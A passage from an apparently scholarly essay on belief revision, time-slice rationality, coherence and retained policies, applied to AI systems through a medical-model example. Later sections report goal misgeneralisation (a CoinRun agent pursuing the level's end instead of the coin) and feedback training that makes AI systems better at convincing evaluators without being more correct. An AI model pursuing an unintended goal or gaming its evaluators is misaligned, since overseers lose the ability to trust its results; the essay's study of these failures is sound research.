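- Expansion, K + p, adds p and everything that follows from K and p together.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that the rest no longer entail p.
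- Revision, K * p, adds p while keeping the set consistent, provided that p is not itself a contradiction.

Revision can be defined using the other two. The believer first gives up the negation of p and then adds p:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Suppose that the medical system accepts these three sentences:

- g: The society's guideline names A.
- r: If the guideline names A, A is the first treatment for C.
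- k: A can harm the kidneys.

Together, g and r entail f, that A is the first treatment for C. If the system learns that A comes as a tablet, it can expand the set without removing anything. But if it learns from a new trial that A is not the first treatment, it must give up f and either g or r. It has no reason to remove k, which does not help to entail f.

Logic alone doesn't determine whether g or r should go, so the theory ranks beliefs by entrenchment. When a believer gives up p, they keep another sentence q only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Suppose the believer gives up f, where g and k have rank 2 and r and f have rank 1. A claim can't be less entrenched than one that entails it, so "f or g" has at least rank 2. That is higher than f's rank, so the believer keeps g. "f or r" is logically equivalent to r, so it has only rank 1, and the believer gives up r. Swapping the ranks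 of g and r reverses the result.

| Sentence | Before the trial | After the trial, r ranked below g | After the trial, g ranked below r |
|---|---|---|---|
| g: guideline names A | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| r: if the guideline names A, A is first | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| k: A can harm the kidneys | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| f: A is the first treatment | accepted | rejected | rejected |

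Both results are consistent, but the result in the last column would be absurd for a system that had just read the guideline. The system would be rejecting a sentence it had good reason to accept, and this would count as a mistake under the formal rules only if the ranking made it one.

The most disputed rule for contraction is called recovery. If a believer gives up p and then adds it back, they must regain everything they gave up:

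K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

Under recovery, contraction should remove so little that restoring p restores the rest. In a version of a counterexample by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, the system reads in a leaflet that A helps both adults and children with C. It then discovers that the leaflet is fiction, so it gives up the claim that A helps adults or children, along with the two more specific claims. Later, a reliable doctor reports only that A helps one group or the other. Recovery then requires the system to believe again that A helps both groups, although its only source for that was the fictional leaflet.

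David Makinson, one of the theory's founders, replied that such examples rely on information about what supports what, which a plain belief set does not contain. That seems a fair defence of recovery as a rule for plain belief sets. But in the example, restoring the two specific claims looks wrong because we know they came from the leaflet.

### Whether minimal change serves truth or economy

Conservatives often mention that changing beliefs takes time and effort. Gärdenfors similarly defended minimal change by appealing to informational economy, the principle that believers should not lose information unnecessarily. These may be good reasons to keep a belief, but they don't make it more likely to be true. The same doubt applies to training methods that penalise changes to a model, since they may preserve errors as well as useful abilities.

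Minimal change can help keep a believer's views accurate if most of them are already true. If 95% of a system's stored claims are true, a claim that it drops unnecessarily and at random will be true 19 times out of 20. But in the invented figures for a model two years after training, only about 41% of its treatment claims were still true, so dropping one at random would remove an error more often than a truth. The rule therefore improves accuracy for some groups of claims and not others, and someone has to check the claims to find out which.

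Schwarz argues from accuracy for a narrower principle, that people should not revise a belief because of information they rationally regarded as irrelevant to it before they received it. He imagines someone who builds an exact copy of her brain and keeps it alive in a vat. On Monday, before she finishes, she is confident that she is an ordinary person. On Friday she switches on the copy, which has the same experiences and apparent memories as she does. Her current evidence might now seem neutral about whether she is the person or the copy.

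Schwarz thinks she should remain confident, because she always knew that she would switch on the copy and never regarded this as a reason to doubt who she was. If she became unsure, she would also become unsure whether she ever went to school, since the copy never did. If her credence that she went to school fell from 1 to 0.5, its inaccuracy, measured as the squared distance from the truth, would rise from 0 to 0.25. She could have predicted this loss of accuracy and avoided it by keeping her earlier belief.

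She would also be vulnerable to a series of losing bets. On Monday she would pay $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if she once went to school. After becoming unsure whether she did, she would sell it back for $0.60, losing $0.30 without learning anything she hadn't expected.

This argument concerns truth, so it answers the suspicion that conservatism can have only practical benefits. But Schwarz notes that his principle is only loosely related to Harman's and McCain's. In his example, the belief was rational to begin with, and he does not claim that holding a belief can make up for a bad origin. The principle could explain why a system should not lose confidence in a well-supported claim merely because an engineer deletes the document that supported it, if the deletion has no bearing on whether the claim is true. It doesn't justify keeping the belief about drug A after the guideline is withdrawn,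 because anyone who relied on the guideline should already have regarded news of its withdrawal as relevant.

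## The view that only the system's present state counts

Under Schwarz's principle, what a person should believe on Friday depends partly on what she believed on Monday. Supporters of the present-state view reject this dependence and think a belief's history matters only through what the believer still has, such as a memory or a written record. Whether the medical model is justified in believing that A is the first treatment for C would then depend on its current parameters, notes and context, not on whether it learned the claim from a guideline or a sales leaflet.

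Hedden (2015) defends a strong form of the view in *Time-slice rationality*. A time-slice is a person as they are at one moment. Hedden argues that, for judging rationality, two time-slices of the same person relate to each other much as time-slices of two different people do. On this view, a doctor's opinions from last year have no more authority over her today than a colleague's do. Sarah Moss defends a similar position, which she calls "time-slice epistemology".

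Hedden is motivated partly by a moderate internalism and partly by the fact that it can be unclear who counts as the same person over time. Such puzzles are ordinary for AI models, because a company can copy one to two servers, where the copies go on to read different things. If rationality required consistency with an earlier self, we might have to decide which copy is the original. On Hedden's view we don't have to, because only each copy's present state counts.

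His view conflicts with a standard rule called Conditionalization. Someone who learns E and nothing else should change her credence in a claim h as follows:

new cr(h) = old cr(h, given E).

Hedden would replace Conditionalization with a rule about what credence fits a person's present evidence. Someone who starts with the right credences and never loses evidence gets the same result from both rules. But suppose a system has a credence of 0.9 that A is the best treatment because it has read a trial report, and an engineer then deletes the report. The remaining evidence supports a credence of only 0.6. The system has learned nothing new, so under Conditionalization it should stay at 0.9. Under Hedden's rule it should drop to 0.6, unless it has some sign that it once had better evidence.

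Hedden also rejects Reflection, the principle that people should defer to the credences they expect to have later. He thinks they should instead defer to anyone they consider an expert. For example, a doctor who expects to be overconfident at the end of a night shift has no reason to adopt that confidence now.

### Answers to forgotten evidence

Evidentialists hold that the justified attitude towards a claim is the one that fits the believer's evidence. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001), the best-known evidentialists, answer the problem of forgotten evidence much as Feldman answered Harman. They point to the nurse's evidence that her beliefs and memory are generally reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they add that when she consciously recalls the claim about A, her recollection presents it as true, much as seeing a cup presents the cup as being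 there.

A language model may not have comparable evidence about itself. The company could supply some by adding the model's results on tests of recent treatment advice to its context.

These answers don't explain what justifies the nurse's belief while she is thinking about something else. Feldman and Conee suggest that she may have a stored justification, evidence she could recall if she needed it. A related proposal is that her present disposition to recall the claim as true justifies the belief. Other stored beliefs might also support it, but Alvin Goldman asks what justifies those. If the answer is always another stored belief, the chain never ends. A coherentist can reply that stored beliefs justify one another by fitting together.

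The proposal about dispositions suits a language model best, since a disposition to answer "drug A" may be all it has. But the proposal's defenders still have to say which dispositions justify which beliefs, because a disposition to repeat a common myth shouldn't justify believing the myth. Frise draws on research in cognitive psychology to argue that internalists have not yet solved the problem of stored beliefs.

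The answer also depends on what belongs to the present state. Barnett's *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence* distinguishes three kinds of internalist: those who count only current conscious states, those who count all current mental states, and those who also count past mental states. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of the first view would count only what is in the context, which would leave the model's stored beliefs without support. Counting its parameters and saved notes as well avoids this, but counting its past states would mean giving up the present-state view.

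Goldman objects that evidentialism treats good and bad origins alike. If one nurse learned about A from a guideline and another from a leaflet, and both have forgotten the source, they may now have the same evidence. In *The justification of memory beliefs*, McGrath draws a helpful distinction between a belief's historical justification and a person's justification for retaining it. Both nurses could be justified in retaining the belief, although only one acquired it well. A company that has archived its training data can still treat claims its model learned from leaflets differently, because those records are part of the company's present evidence.

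### Answers to forgotten defeat

In the case of the boxes in the basement, Feldman and McGrath accept a conclusion that many philosophers resist: once the woman forgets her husband's remark, it no longer defeats her belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue by elimination. She no longer has any reason to give up the belief, and she shouldn't suspend judgement because she still vividly remembers seeing what looked like boxes, so belief is the only attitude left.

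This argument works only if some support for the belief survives. The woman has her visual memory, but a medical model that has lost the withdrawal notice may have no support for A except its own tendency to recommend A. If that tendency isn't evidence, suspending judgement would fit the model's evidence better.

A person who remembers that there was an objection to her belief, but not what it was, still has a reason for doubt. Similarly, a medical system that has to discard a long notice to save space could keep a short entry recording that it once read something against its advice on C. The entry would prompt it to check again.

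### Whether rationality applies to change

Schwarz thinks that time-slice epistemologists misunderstand rules such as Conditionalization by picturing someone who looks up her old credences and wonders why she should prefer them to anyone else's. In his view, the rules govern how one state should develop into the next, so the person doesn't need access to the earlier state. Podgorski (2016) also defends norms on change against Hedden. He argues that even if the attitudes a person should have at a time never depended directly on her attitudes at other times, this would not rule out such norms.

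Schwarz asks us to imagine a creature made by joining one-second segments of different rational people in random order. Each segment is coherent, but we wouldn't recognise the whole as a rational agent, or even as an agent. In a more ordinary case, someone watches two apples go into an empty box and one come out. She should believe that one apple is left, and Schwarz thinks this assumes she should have kept the information that two went in. A defender of the present-state view can say that what she should believe depends on whether she remembers this. Schwarz replies that forgetting is a failure by the standard of an ideal believer, although people with limited memories may sensibly discard some information.

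He also argues that tying belief to present evidence would let people manipulate what they ought to believe. Someone afraid that a lump in her neck is cancer could have 100 copies of herself made, identical except that the lump is harmless in every copy. If she then can't tell from her evidence whether she is the original, she should be confident that her lump is harmless. A medical system's evidence could be manipulated much more easily, by deleting records. If a company removed every withdrawal notice from the system's notes, its advice might fit the remaining evidence perfectly. An evidentialist can still blame the company, which knows what it deleted.

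One way to resist the example of the copies is to count only genuine memories as evidence, since a new copy has none. Schwarz answers with an example in which one of three chests contains a treasure. A woman sees inside the red chest on Monday and the green chest on Tuesday. She knows that if she finds the treasure in either, the experimenter will replace her memory overnight with one of an empty chest. By Wednesday she seems to remember two empty chests, wherever the treasure is.

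If the treasure is in the blue chest, both memories are genuine, so her evidence strongly favours blue. If it is in the red or green chest, she has one genuine memory of an empty chest, which leaves blue and one other chest. So her credence in blue should rise from 1/3 to at least 1/2 in every case, and she could have predicted this on Sunday. Schwarz thinks she should stay at 1/3 for each chest, because what she believes on Wednesday can't reflect what she saw. Similarly, if a medical system knows that its notes reset every night to "no withdrawals found", it shouldn't treat that entry as evidence that the guideline still stands.

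### Whether language models can be rational in changing their beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Hedden's for many language models, but they don't deny that norms on change apply to people. They argue that Bayesian updating is a response to evidence, which people get by observing the world or communicating with others, and that it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. Developers can change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning or editing it, but these are external modifications. If an engineer edits the model to recommend drug B, its belief has changed, but the model has not reasoned well or badly.

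The resulting state can be assessed. If the edited model believes both that B is the only first treatment for C and that A is, its beliefs conflict, however they arose. Hofweber and colleagues apply this norm only to models that aim at truth, for example because they were fine-tuned for truthfulness. They add that current methods of updating models fall far short of ideal Bayesian updating.

Even for those models, an inconsistency is hard to interpret. A model learns from texts that contradict one another, whereas people learn from a world that contains no contradictions. If a model gives conflicting answers about A, it may be incoherent, or it may be accurately modelling inconsistent text. To tell which, researchers would need to control how consistent the training text was.

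The argument about change is less convincing for a system that can search and keep notes. Suppose the medical system searches the society's website, reads that the guideline has been withdrawn, stops recommending A and saves a note for later consultations. The content of the notice has changed its answers without an engineer's intervention, much as a colleague's message might change a doctor's. It seems reasonable to say that the system would be making a mistake if it ignored the notice. Hofweber and colleagues allow that future models could be subject to norms on change if we can make sense of the models having evidence.

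The objection that the system is only producing text that fits its context applies equally to its present beliefs, so it gives no reason to accept norms on states while rejecting norms on change. A stronger objection is that the parameters still haven't changed in response to anything. The norm applies to the whole system of parameters, notes and context, and only as long as the system consults the note.

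Defenders of present-state norms also have to decide what counts as one system. Hedden points out in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity* that an agent is irrational if it holds contradictory beliefs, but two agents can disagree without either being irrational. Suppose the note records that A is no longer the first treatment, while the parameters still encode A as the first. If the note and the parameters belong to one agent, that agent is incoherent, but if they are two agents, they may both be coherent. For unclear cases, Hedden proposes that there are vastly more agents than we might have thought. We could then assess the model both with and without its notes, but the doctor mainly needs the combination to be coherent, because that is what she consults.

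### The accuracy argument for coherence

A believer who aims at truth has a reason to be coherent that doesn't depend on her past. Hofweber and colleagues take the argument from the philosopher James Joyce. It measures inaccuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and truth values. For a claim p and its negation, the score is

(v − cr(p))² + ((1 − v) − cr(not-p))²,

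where v is 1 if p is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better.

Let p be the claim that A is the first treatment for C. A researcher can measure a model's credence in p and in not-p with separate questions, and the two numbers need not add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.7 and 0.5. If p is true, the total squared error is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34. If p is false, it is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. Lowering both credences by 0.1 makes them add up to 1 and reduces the error in both cases.

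| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.805 |

Joyce proved that this holds generally. If credences violate the rules of probability, some other credences obey those rules and are more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be. A model therefore has a reason to avoid 0.7 and 0.5 even without information about whether A works or where its belief came from.

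The improvement is small, though, and only coherent pairs with a credence in p between about 0.59 and 0.61 are more accurate than the original incoherent pair whether p is true or false. Credences of 0.95 in p and 0.05 in not-p are also coherent, but if p is false they are much less accurate than the original pair.

### Training a model towards coherence

*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson, 2022) reports an early experiment testing whether a language model could make its own beliefs more coherent. Betz and Richardson trained 120 models from scratch on an artificial language that could only express rankings of 200 items, for instance by height. The training texts came from groups of 5, 15 or 25 simulated authors, who each ranked the items consistently but disagreed with one another.

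When most authors had expressed a view on a sentence, a model's credence in it was close to the share who accepted it. This can produce contradictions even when every author is consistent. Suppose three authors rank drugs A, B and D from best to worst as A-B-D, B-D-A and D-A-B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above D, and two put D above A. A model that copies these shares has a credence of 2/3 in each claim, although the three claims can't all be true. By Betz and Richardson's measure, the two lowest credences in such a trio should add up to no more than 1, but here they add up to 4/3. Some of their models broke this rule in up to a fifth of trios.

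Betz and Richardson then had each model train on its own writing. At each of 600 steps, they prompted it with sentences it strongly believed, and it wrote texts that tended to draw out their consequences. They then trained it to fill in missing parts of sentences selected from the texts that the model scored highest. Among models trained on 15 authors who disagreed widely and left many of their beliefs unstated, the share of trios that broke the rule fell from roughly 15% to under 4%. Further training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement.

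The likely explanation is that the models sometimes wrote sentences they had previously disbelieved, because those sentences followed from others they believed, and that training on these sentences then changed the models' credences. In a 2023 follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson introduced new evidence after a period of self-training. Models that continued the self-training updated their other beliefs on this evidence roughly as Bayesian rules require.

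This case falls between the two that Hofweber and colleagues distinguish. The experimenters supplied the evidence from outside, but the models' own inferences helped determine what else changed. However, both experiments used small models and a language with only two relations. In the earlier one, Betz and Richardson left open whether the method would work for models trained on natural language.

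### Coherent systems that are false

The earlier experiment also had no correct ranking, so it couldn't show whether greater coherence brought the models closer to the truth. If there had been a correct ranking, a model could have ended up with its exact reverse, which would be perfectly consistent but wrong about all 19,900 pairs of items.

The main objection to relying on coherence is that several incompatible systems of belief can each be coherent, though at most one can be entirely true. Conservatism faced the same problem. Coherence can even count against a correction. Suppose the medical system believes that A is the first treatment, that the pharmacy should stock A and that the guideline is in force. If it then reads that the guideline has been withdrawn, it could restore coherence by dismissing the notice as a mistake, giving up one new belief instead of several old ones.

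Defenders of the accuracy argument can correctly reply that they never claimed coherence was enough, only that incoherent credences have an avoidable fault. But removing that fault leaves other faults in place, so coherence alone can't justify keeping the belief about A.

Evidentialists can give a fuller reply, because they require beliefs to fit both the evidence and each other. A notice the system has just read on the society's own website is evidence, and the system can't dismiss it merely because it is inconvenient. This reply works best for systems that receive new information. A model that has only its parameters may have no evidence against a coherent but outdated set of beliefs.

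Coherence can also be evidence of truth when the beliefs have independent sources, such as trials by separate teams. Sources that merely repeat the guideline aren't independent, and neither are texts that a model writes for its own training. Searching the web doesn't guarantee independence either. A system that searches only for pages recommending A will probably find many, so it also has to search for notices that the guideline has been withdrawn.

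## Whether the same answers hold for learned policies

The medical model keeps both a belief about A and a policy of recommending A. People judge a policy by how well it serves a goal in the situations where they use it, not by whether it is true, so a policy can stop being worth keeping if the goal or the situations change.

Suppose a hospital chose drug A because it prevents the most relapses, and later decides to give more weight to getting patients home quickly. The model may still be right that drug A prevents the most relapses, but if patients on drug B go home sooner, recommending A may now be the worse policy.

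### How a sound policy can fail without changing

Suppose the model picks a suitable treatment for 98% of patients who have only C, and for 40% of those who also have kidney disease. When the hospital adopts the model, 5% of its patients with C have kidney disease, so the overall success rate is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951, or about 95%.

The hospital then opens a kidney unit, and the share of patients with kidney disease rises to 40%. The success rate becomes

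0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.748, or about 75%.

The model's parameters and its success rate with each group of patients are the same as before. No guideline has changed, and the model's beliefs about the drugs may be as accurate as they were. The policy was good for the patients the hospital used to have.

If r is the share of patients with kidney disease, the success rate is 0.98 − 0.58r. A hospital that requires a 90% success rate should no longer use the model for every patient once r passes about 14%. If the only alternative is a doctor who chooses well for 85% of patients in both groups, the model remains the better choice until r passes about 22%. Whether the policy is still justified therefore depends partly on what else is available. The hospital could also keep the model for patients who have only C and send the rest to the doctor. That would give a success rate of about 93% even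 with r at 40%.

### Knowing how and knowing that

One belief did become false in this example, the hospital's belief that the model's way of choosing treatments works well there. If having a policy were just having a belief of that kind, the five positions would apply to policies unchanged. Philosophers have long disputed a similar question. Intellectualists hold that knowing how to do something consists in knowing that something is true, for instance that a certain way of moving is a way to swim.

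Gilbert Ryle attacked this view in the 1940s. His most famous argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets it out, is that the view leads to a regress. If people had to consider a proposition before doing anything intelligently, they would have to consider that proposition intelligently too, which would require considering another one first, and so on, so they would never act. Carl Ginet replied that people can act on what they know without considering it. For example, someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door without thinking about how doors open.

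Another of Ryle's objections is harder to answer. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows a truth about how to swim but might still drown. Some intellectualists reply that she doesn't yet know this truth in a practical way. Carlotta Pavese compares practical knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already perform. Critics find the idea of a practical way of knowing obscure, or suspect that it assumes the know-how it was meant to explain.

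Language models can show a similar gap. Even the strongest model that Zeng and colleagues tested recognised some changes in the medical evidence without fully incorporating them into its recommendations. An intellectualist could say that the model had not fully understood those changes. Either way, a company shouldn't assume that a model will follow a new guideline just because it can state the guideline.

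Research on amnesia seems to support Ryle. Bzdak's *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* discusses Henry M., a patient who could learn and retain new skills but not new facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an artist who lost all knowledge of language through brain damage but still remembered how to paint. Several philosophers conclude that knowing how depends on procedural memory, while knowing that depends on a separate system for facts. De Brigard argues in *Know-How, Intellectualism, and Memory Systems* that the two systems are not clearly separate and that much of the evidence for their independence is misconstrued or incomplete. He doesn't think this vindicates intellectualism, because the philosophers' categories do not match the psychologists'. The argument from amnesia is even harder to apply to a language model, because its answers and actions come from the same parameters.

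This dispute makes little difference to whether a policy is justified. If the model's policy includes a claim that its way of choosing treatments works, the claim must be that it works for some goal and some range of patients. If the policy includes no such claim, we can still ask how often it succeeds, and the answer depends on the same goal and patients. The dispute matters more for how to correct a policy. Ryle thought that people can be told truths but have to acquire skills gradually, through training. If a model's policy is like a skill in this way, putting a correction in the model's context may not be enough.

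### When to leave a settled policy alone

A hospital can't reassess its use of the model before every prescription. Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, explains why people similarly don't reconsider most of their intentions. Deliberation takes time, and people need settled plans to coordinate with each other and with their own later actions. The medical model's policy may not be an intention, since the model may never have deliberated about it, but the hospital's decision to keep using the model is close to one.

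Bratman holds that it can be reasonable to act on an intention even if reconsidering it would have led to a better choice. Suppose the hospital learns that a rival model would save it £2,000 over the rest of its contract, but reviewing and replacing the current model would cost £10,000. The hospital would prefer the rival if it reviewed the question, but the review isn't worth the cost. If the rival would save £50,000 instead, the hospital should reconsider.

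People usually can't work out these costs and benefits each time, because that would itself take deliberation. Instead, they rely on habits of noticing when something needs another look. Bratman judges such habits by their long-term effects, so keeping an intention can be reasonable when it results from a good habit, even if reconsidering would have been better in that case. He makes an exception when reconsidering would obviously be worthwhile. People should then reconsider regardless of their habits, unless they have reason to distrust their own judgement, because otherwise they would be following a rule for its benefits while knowing that it was doing harm.

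Bratman suggests that people designing an artificial agent may not need this exception. They can choose whichever general strategy works best overall, even if it sometimes makes the agent keep an intention that is obviously worth dropping. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how such a strategy could help. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending at midnight to drink a toxin the next afternoon, which would make them ill for a while. The payment depends on the intention, and by the afternoon they already know whether they have the money, so they have no reason left to drink. Someone who foresees this may be unable to form the intention. In Edward McClennen's version, a machine also tests whether the person can carry out the plan. An agent built to stick to its plans could pass the test and collect the money.

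But the designer chose the strategy for its effects and must still reconsider it when those effects change. A company might reasonably build a medical agent that can't abandon approved treatment rules on its own, because it would sometimes do so by mistake. Once the kidney unit opens and the company sees the new figures, it has an obvious reason to reconsider, even though the agent cannot.

Any automatic check for whether to reconsider has to take little computation. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) designed an artificial agent whose existing plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do. The agent ignores options that conflict with its plans unless a separate mechanism lets one through for deliberation. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani points out that this mechanism would be pointless if it took as much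 computation as deliberating, so it can't perfectly predict what the agent would decide. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is good enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no computation.

The medical example also has signals that are easy to monitor. A program can check weekly whether the guideline is still in force. It can also count how many patients with C have kidney disease, without judging any of the model's answers. Neither check would reveal a change in what the hospital wants from treatment, so someone at the hospital would have to report that.

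Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, connects this account to retained beliefs by calling both beliefs and intentions "summary attitudes" when people keep them without their original grounds but expect them still to be warranted. When time for deliberation is scarce, he argues, people should retain such an attitude if they take it to be correctly preserved and still warranted. They can usually judge this without repeating the deliberation, by asking whether they are in a better position to decide now than they were originally. A hospital that has just received a withdrawal notice or new patient figures is in a better position, so it can't rely on its old decision in the same way.

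### Goal misgeneralisation

In the kidney example, the model could not treat a particular group of patients well. A policy can also fail with its abilities intact because training produced a different goal from the one intended, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

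In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

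Going right and going to the coin had always earned the same reward in training. The agent might also have learned to go to the wall at the end. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had apparently learned different substitutes for the goal of reaching the coin.

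An agent can score moderately well without having the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline that chose randomly between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test to separate a wrong goal from a lack of ability. It compares the probability of an agent's path if the agent is pursuing a goal with the probability of that path if the agent is following a fixed set of responses. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but the path is more probable if the agent is pursuing a goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck when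 its starting point moved, the probability was 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check: whether a policy that does badly at the intended goal still does well at the goal it is suspected of pursuing instead.

More varied training can help. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more often when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it. These remedies worked because the researchers knew which two goals to separate. Developers of a more general system may not know this, which is one reason to audit for hidden objectives.

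The CoinRun policy did not lose its justification in quite the same way as the policy in the kidney example. The training results justified using the agent in levels with the coin at the right, and they still do. But they never justified expecting it to find coins elsewhere, a limit that moving the coin revealed.

A medical model could have the same limitation. Suppose its developers want it to recommend whichever option is in the current guideline, and that option is A throughout training. A policy of always recommending A would receive the same ratings as the intended policy, and the two would give different recommendations only after the guideline changed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general formal version of this point. If an agent's training is consistent with two substantially different goals, the agent may pursue the unintended one in new situations.

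For language-model agents, this is better supported by argument than by recent experiments. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training on feedback may reward agents for appearing correct rather than completing the task, and that even a small difference in goals could affect many later actions in a long task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment as its example. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an older test in which DeepMind's language model Gopher asked redundant questions while evaluating mathematical expressions with no unknown values. It seemed to have learned to always ask something, rather than to ask only when it needed information. This failure is mild, and the test doesn't show how often modern agents have the wrong goal in more serious tasks.

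### Penalties on changing what a model has learned

If a retained policy no longer suits its purpose, developers can train the model further. But training a network on a new task can quickly destroy its ability to do an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Some training methods therefore penalise change, which favours the old policy much as conservatism favours beliefs already held.

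Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation. When a network that has learned task A begins task B, the method minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)².

L_B is the error on task B, and θ*_A,ᵢ is the value of parameter i after task A. Fᵢ estimates how important that parameter was to task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty grows as a parameter moves away from its old value, and it grows faster for the more important parameters.

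Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, with an old value of 0, and the error on the new task is (θ − 1)²/2. The method sets θ to 1/(1 + λF). If λF is 1, θ is 0.5, halfway between the old value and the best value for the new task, which is 1. If λF is 9, θ is 0.1.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, switching from one game to another. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Agents trained with the penalty learned several games, while those trained without it never learned more than one, and their total score stayed below 1 out of 10.

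Another kind of penalty applies to a model's choices rather than its parameters. Developers often start from a reference policy, π_ref, and look for a new policy π that maximises

Σₐ π(a) r(a) − β Σₐ π(a) log[π(a) / π_ref(a)],

where r(a) is the reward for action a. The second sum measures how far the new policy has diverged from the reference, and β sets how much that matters. At the optimum, r(a) − β log[π(a) / π_ref(a)] must be the same for every action the policy can take, because otherwise shifting probability between two actions would improve the total. It follows that

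π(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β).

Suppose the reference policy recommends A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The guideline then changes, so developers give a reward of 0 for A and 1 for B. At β = 1, the new probability of recommending B is

0.1e / (0.9 + 0.1e) ≈ 0.23.

The model would still recommend A 77% of the time, even though every reward favours B. At β = 0.25, the exponential becomes e⁴ (about 54.6), and the probability of B rises to about 86%.

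The result also depends heavily on the reference policy. If that policy had recommended B with probability 0.001, the new policy would recommend B with probability of only about 0.05, even at β = 0.25. If the reference policy had never recommended B, no finite reward could make the new policy do so.

### What entitles the old policy to this weight

Kirkpatrick and colleagues justify their penalty with Bayes' theorem. If the data for tasks A and B are independent, a Bayesian learner's probability distribution over the parameters after task A contains everything that task A's data showed about them. The learner can start task B from this distribution without looking at the old data again. Elastic weight consolidation approximates the distribution with a bell curve around the old parameters. On this account, the old parameters deserve weight because they summarise evidence, not merely because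 the model already has them.

The approximation can give some evidence too much weight, however. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, argues that the method's penalties are not well justified for more than two tasks and might count data from earlier tasks twice. For example, suppose the data for tasks A, B and C favour parameter values of 0, 1 and 1, and all three deserve equal weight. The best single value is 2/3. If a model learns the tasks in order, the penalty for A leaves it at 1/2 after task B. If it then learns C with separate penalties for moving away from 0 and from 1/2, it ends at

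(0 + 1/2 + 1) / 3 = 1/2.

Task A affected the result both directly and through the value reached after task B, so its data have a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

Even without double-counting, the Bayesian argument assumes that the old data are still good evidence about what the model should do. The importance scores don't test this assumption. If a parameter was essential for recommending A, the penalty protects it whether or not the guideline has since been withdrawn. Developers who keep the old training data can avoid this problem by removing outdated examples and training on the rest along with the new data. But Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that storing and replaying data becomes impractical when there are many tasks.

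One reason to penalize departures from the reference policy is that the reward may be flawed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Staying close to the reference policy limits how much harm such a reward can do. The reference-policy formula also resembles Bayes' theorem, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential as the new evidence. This resemblance is a weaker reason for the penalty, because a reward isn't the probability of an observation and the resemblance doesn't tell developers which β to choose.

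This argument depends on the old policy being better than the one that training on the reward alone would produce. Developers might check the reward for drug A against the current guideline and find it correct. They would then have good reason to lower β for that task, while keeping it higher for tasks where ratings are less reliable.

### How the five positions judge a retained policy

The view that only people can be justified applies easily to policies. We have to decide whether the hospital has good reason to keep using a model's policy, but not whether the policy aims at anything. The hospital's reasons should include how well the model does with each group of patients, how common each group is now, and whether the measure of success still reflects what the hospital wants. If an agent acts without waiting for approval, the people who allowed this need those reasons in advance and a way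 to stop the agent.

A supporter of reason maintenance would record the goal and conditions for which someone approved a policy, and withdraw approval when either no longer applies. This could have caught the change in the kidney example if the record had included a limit on the share of patients with kidney disease. Someone has to choose that limit, because a policy's success changes by degrees. The system also needs a way to block or replace a policy whose approval has been withdrawn, as it does for beliefs stored in parameters.

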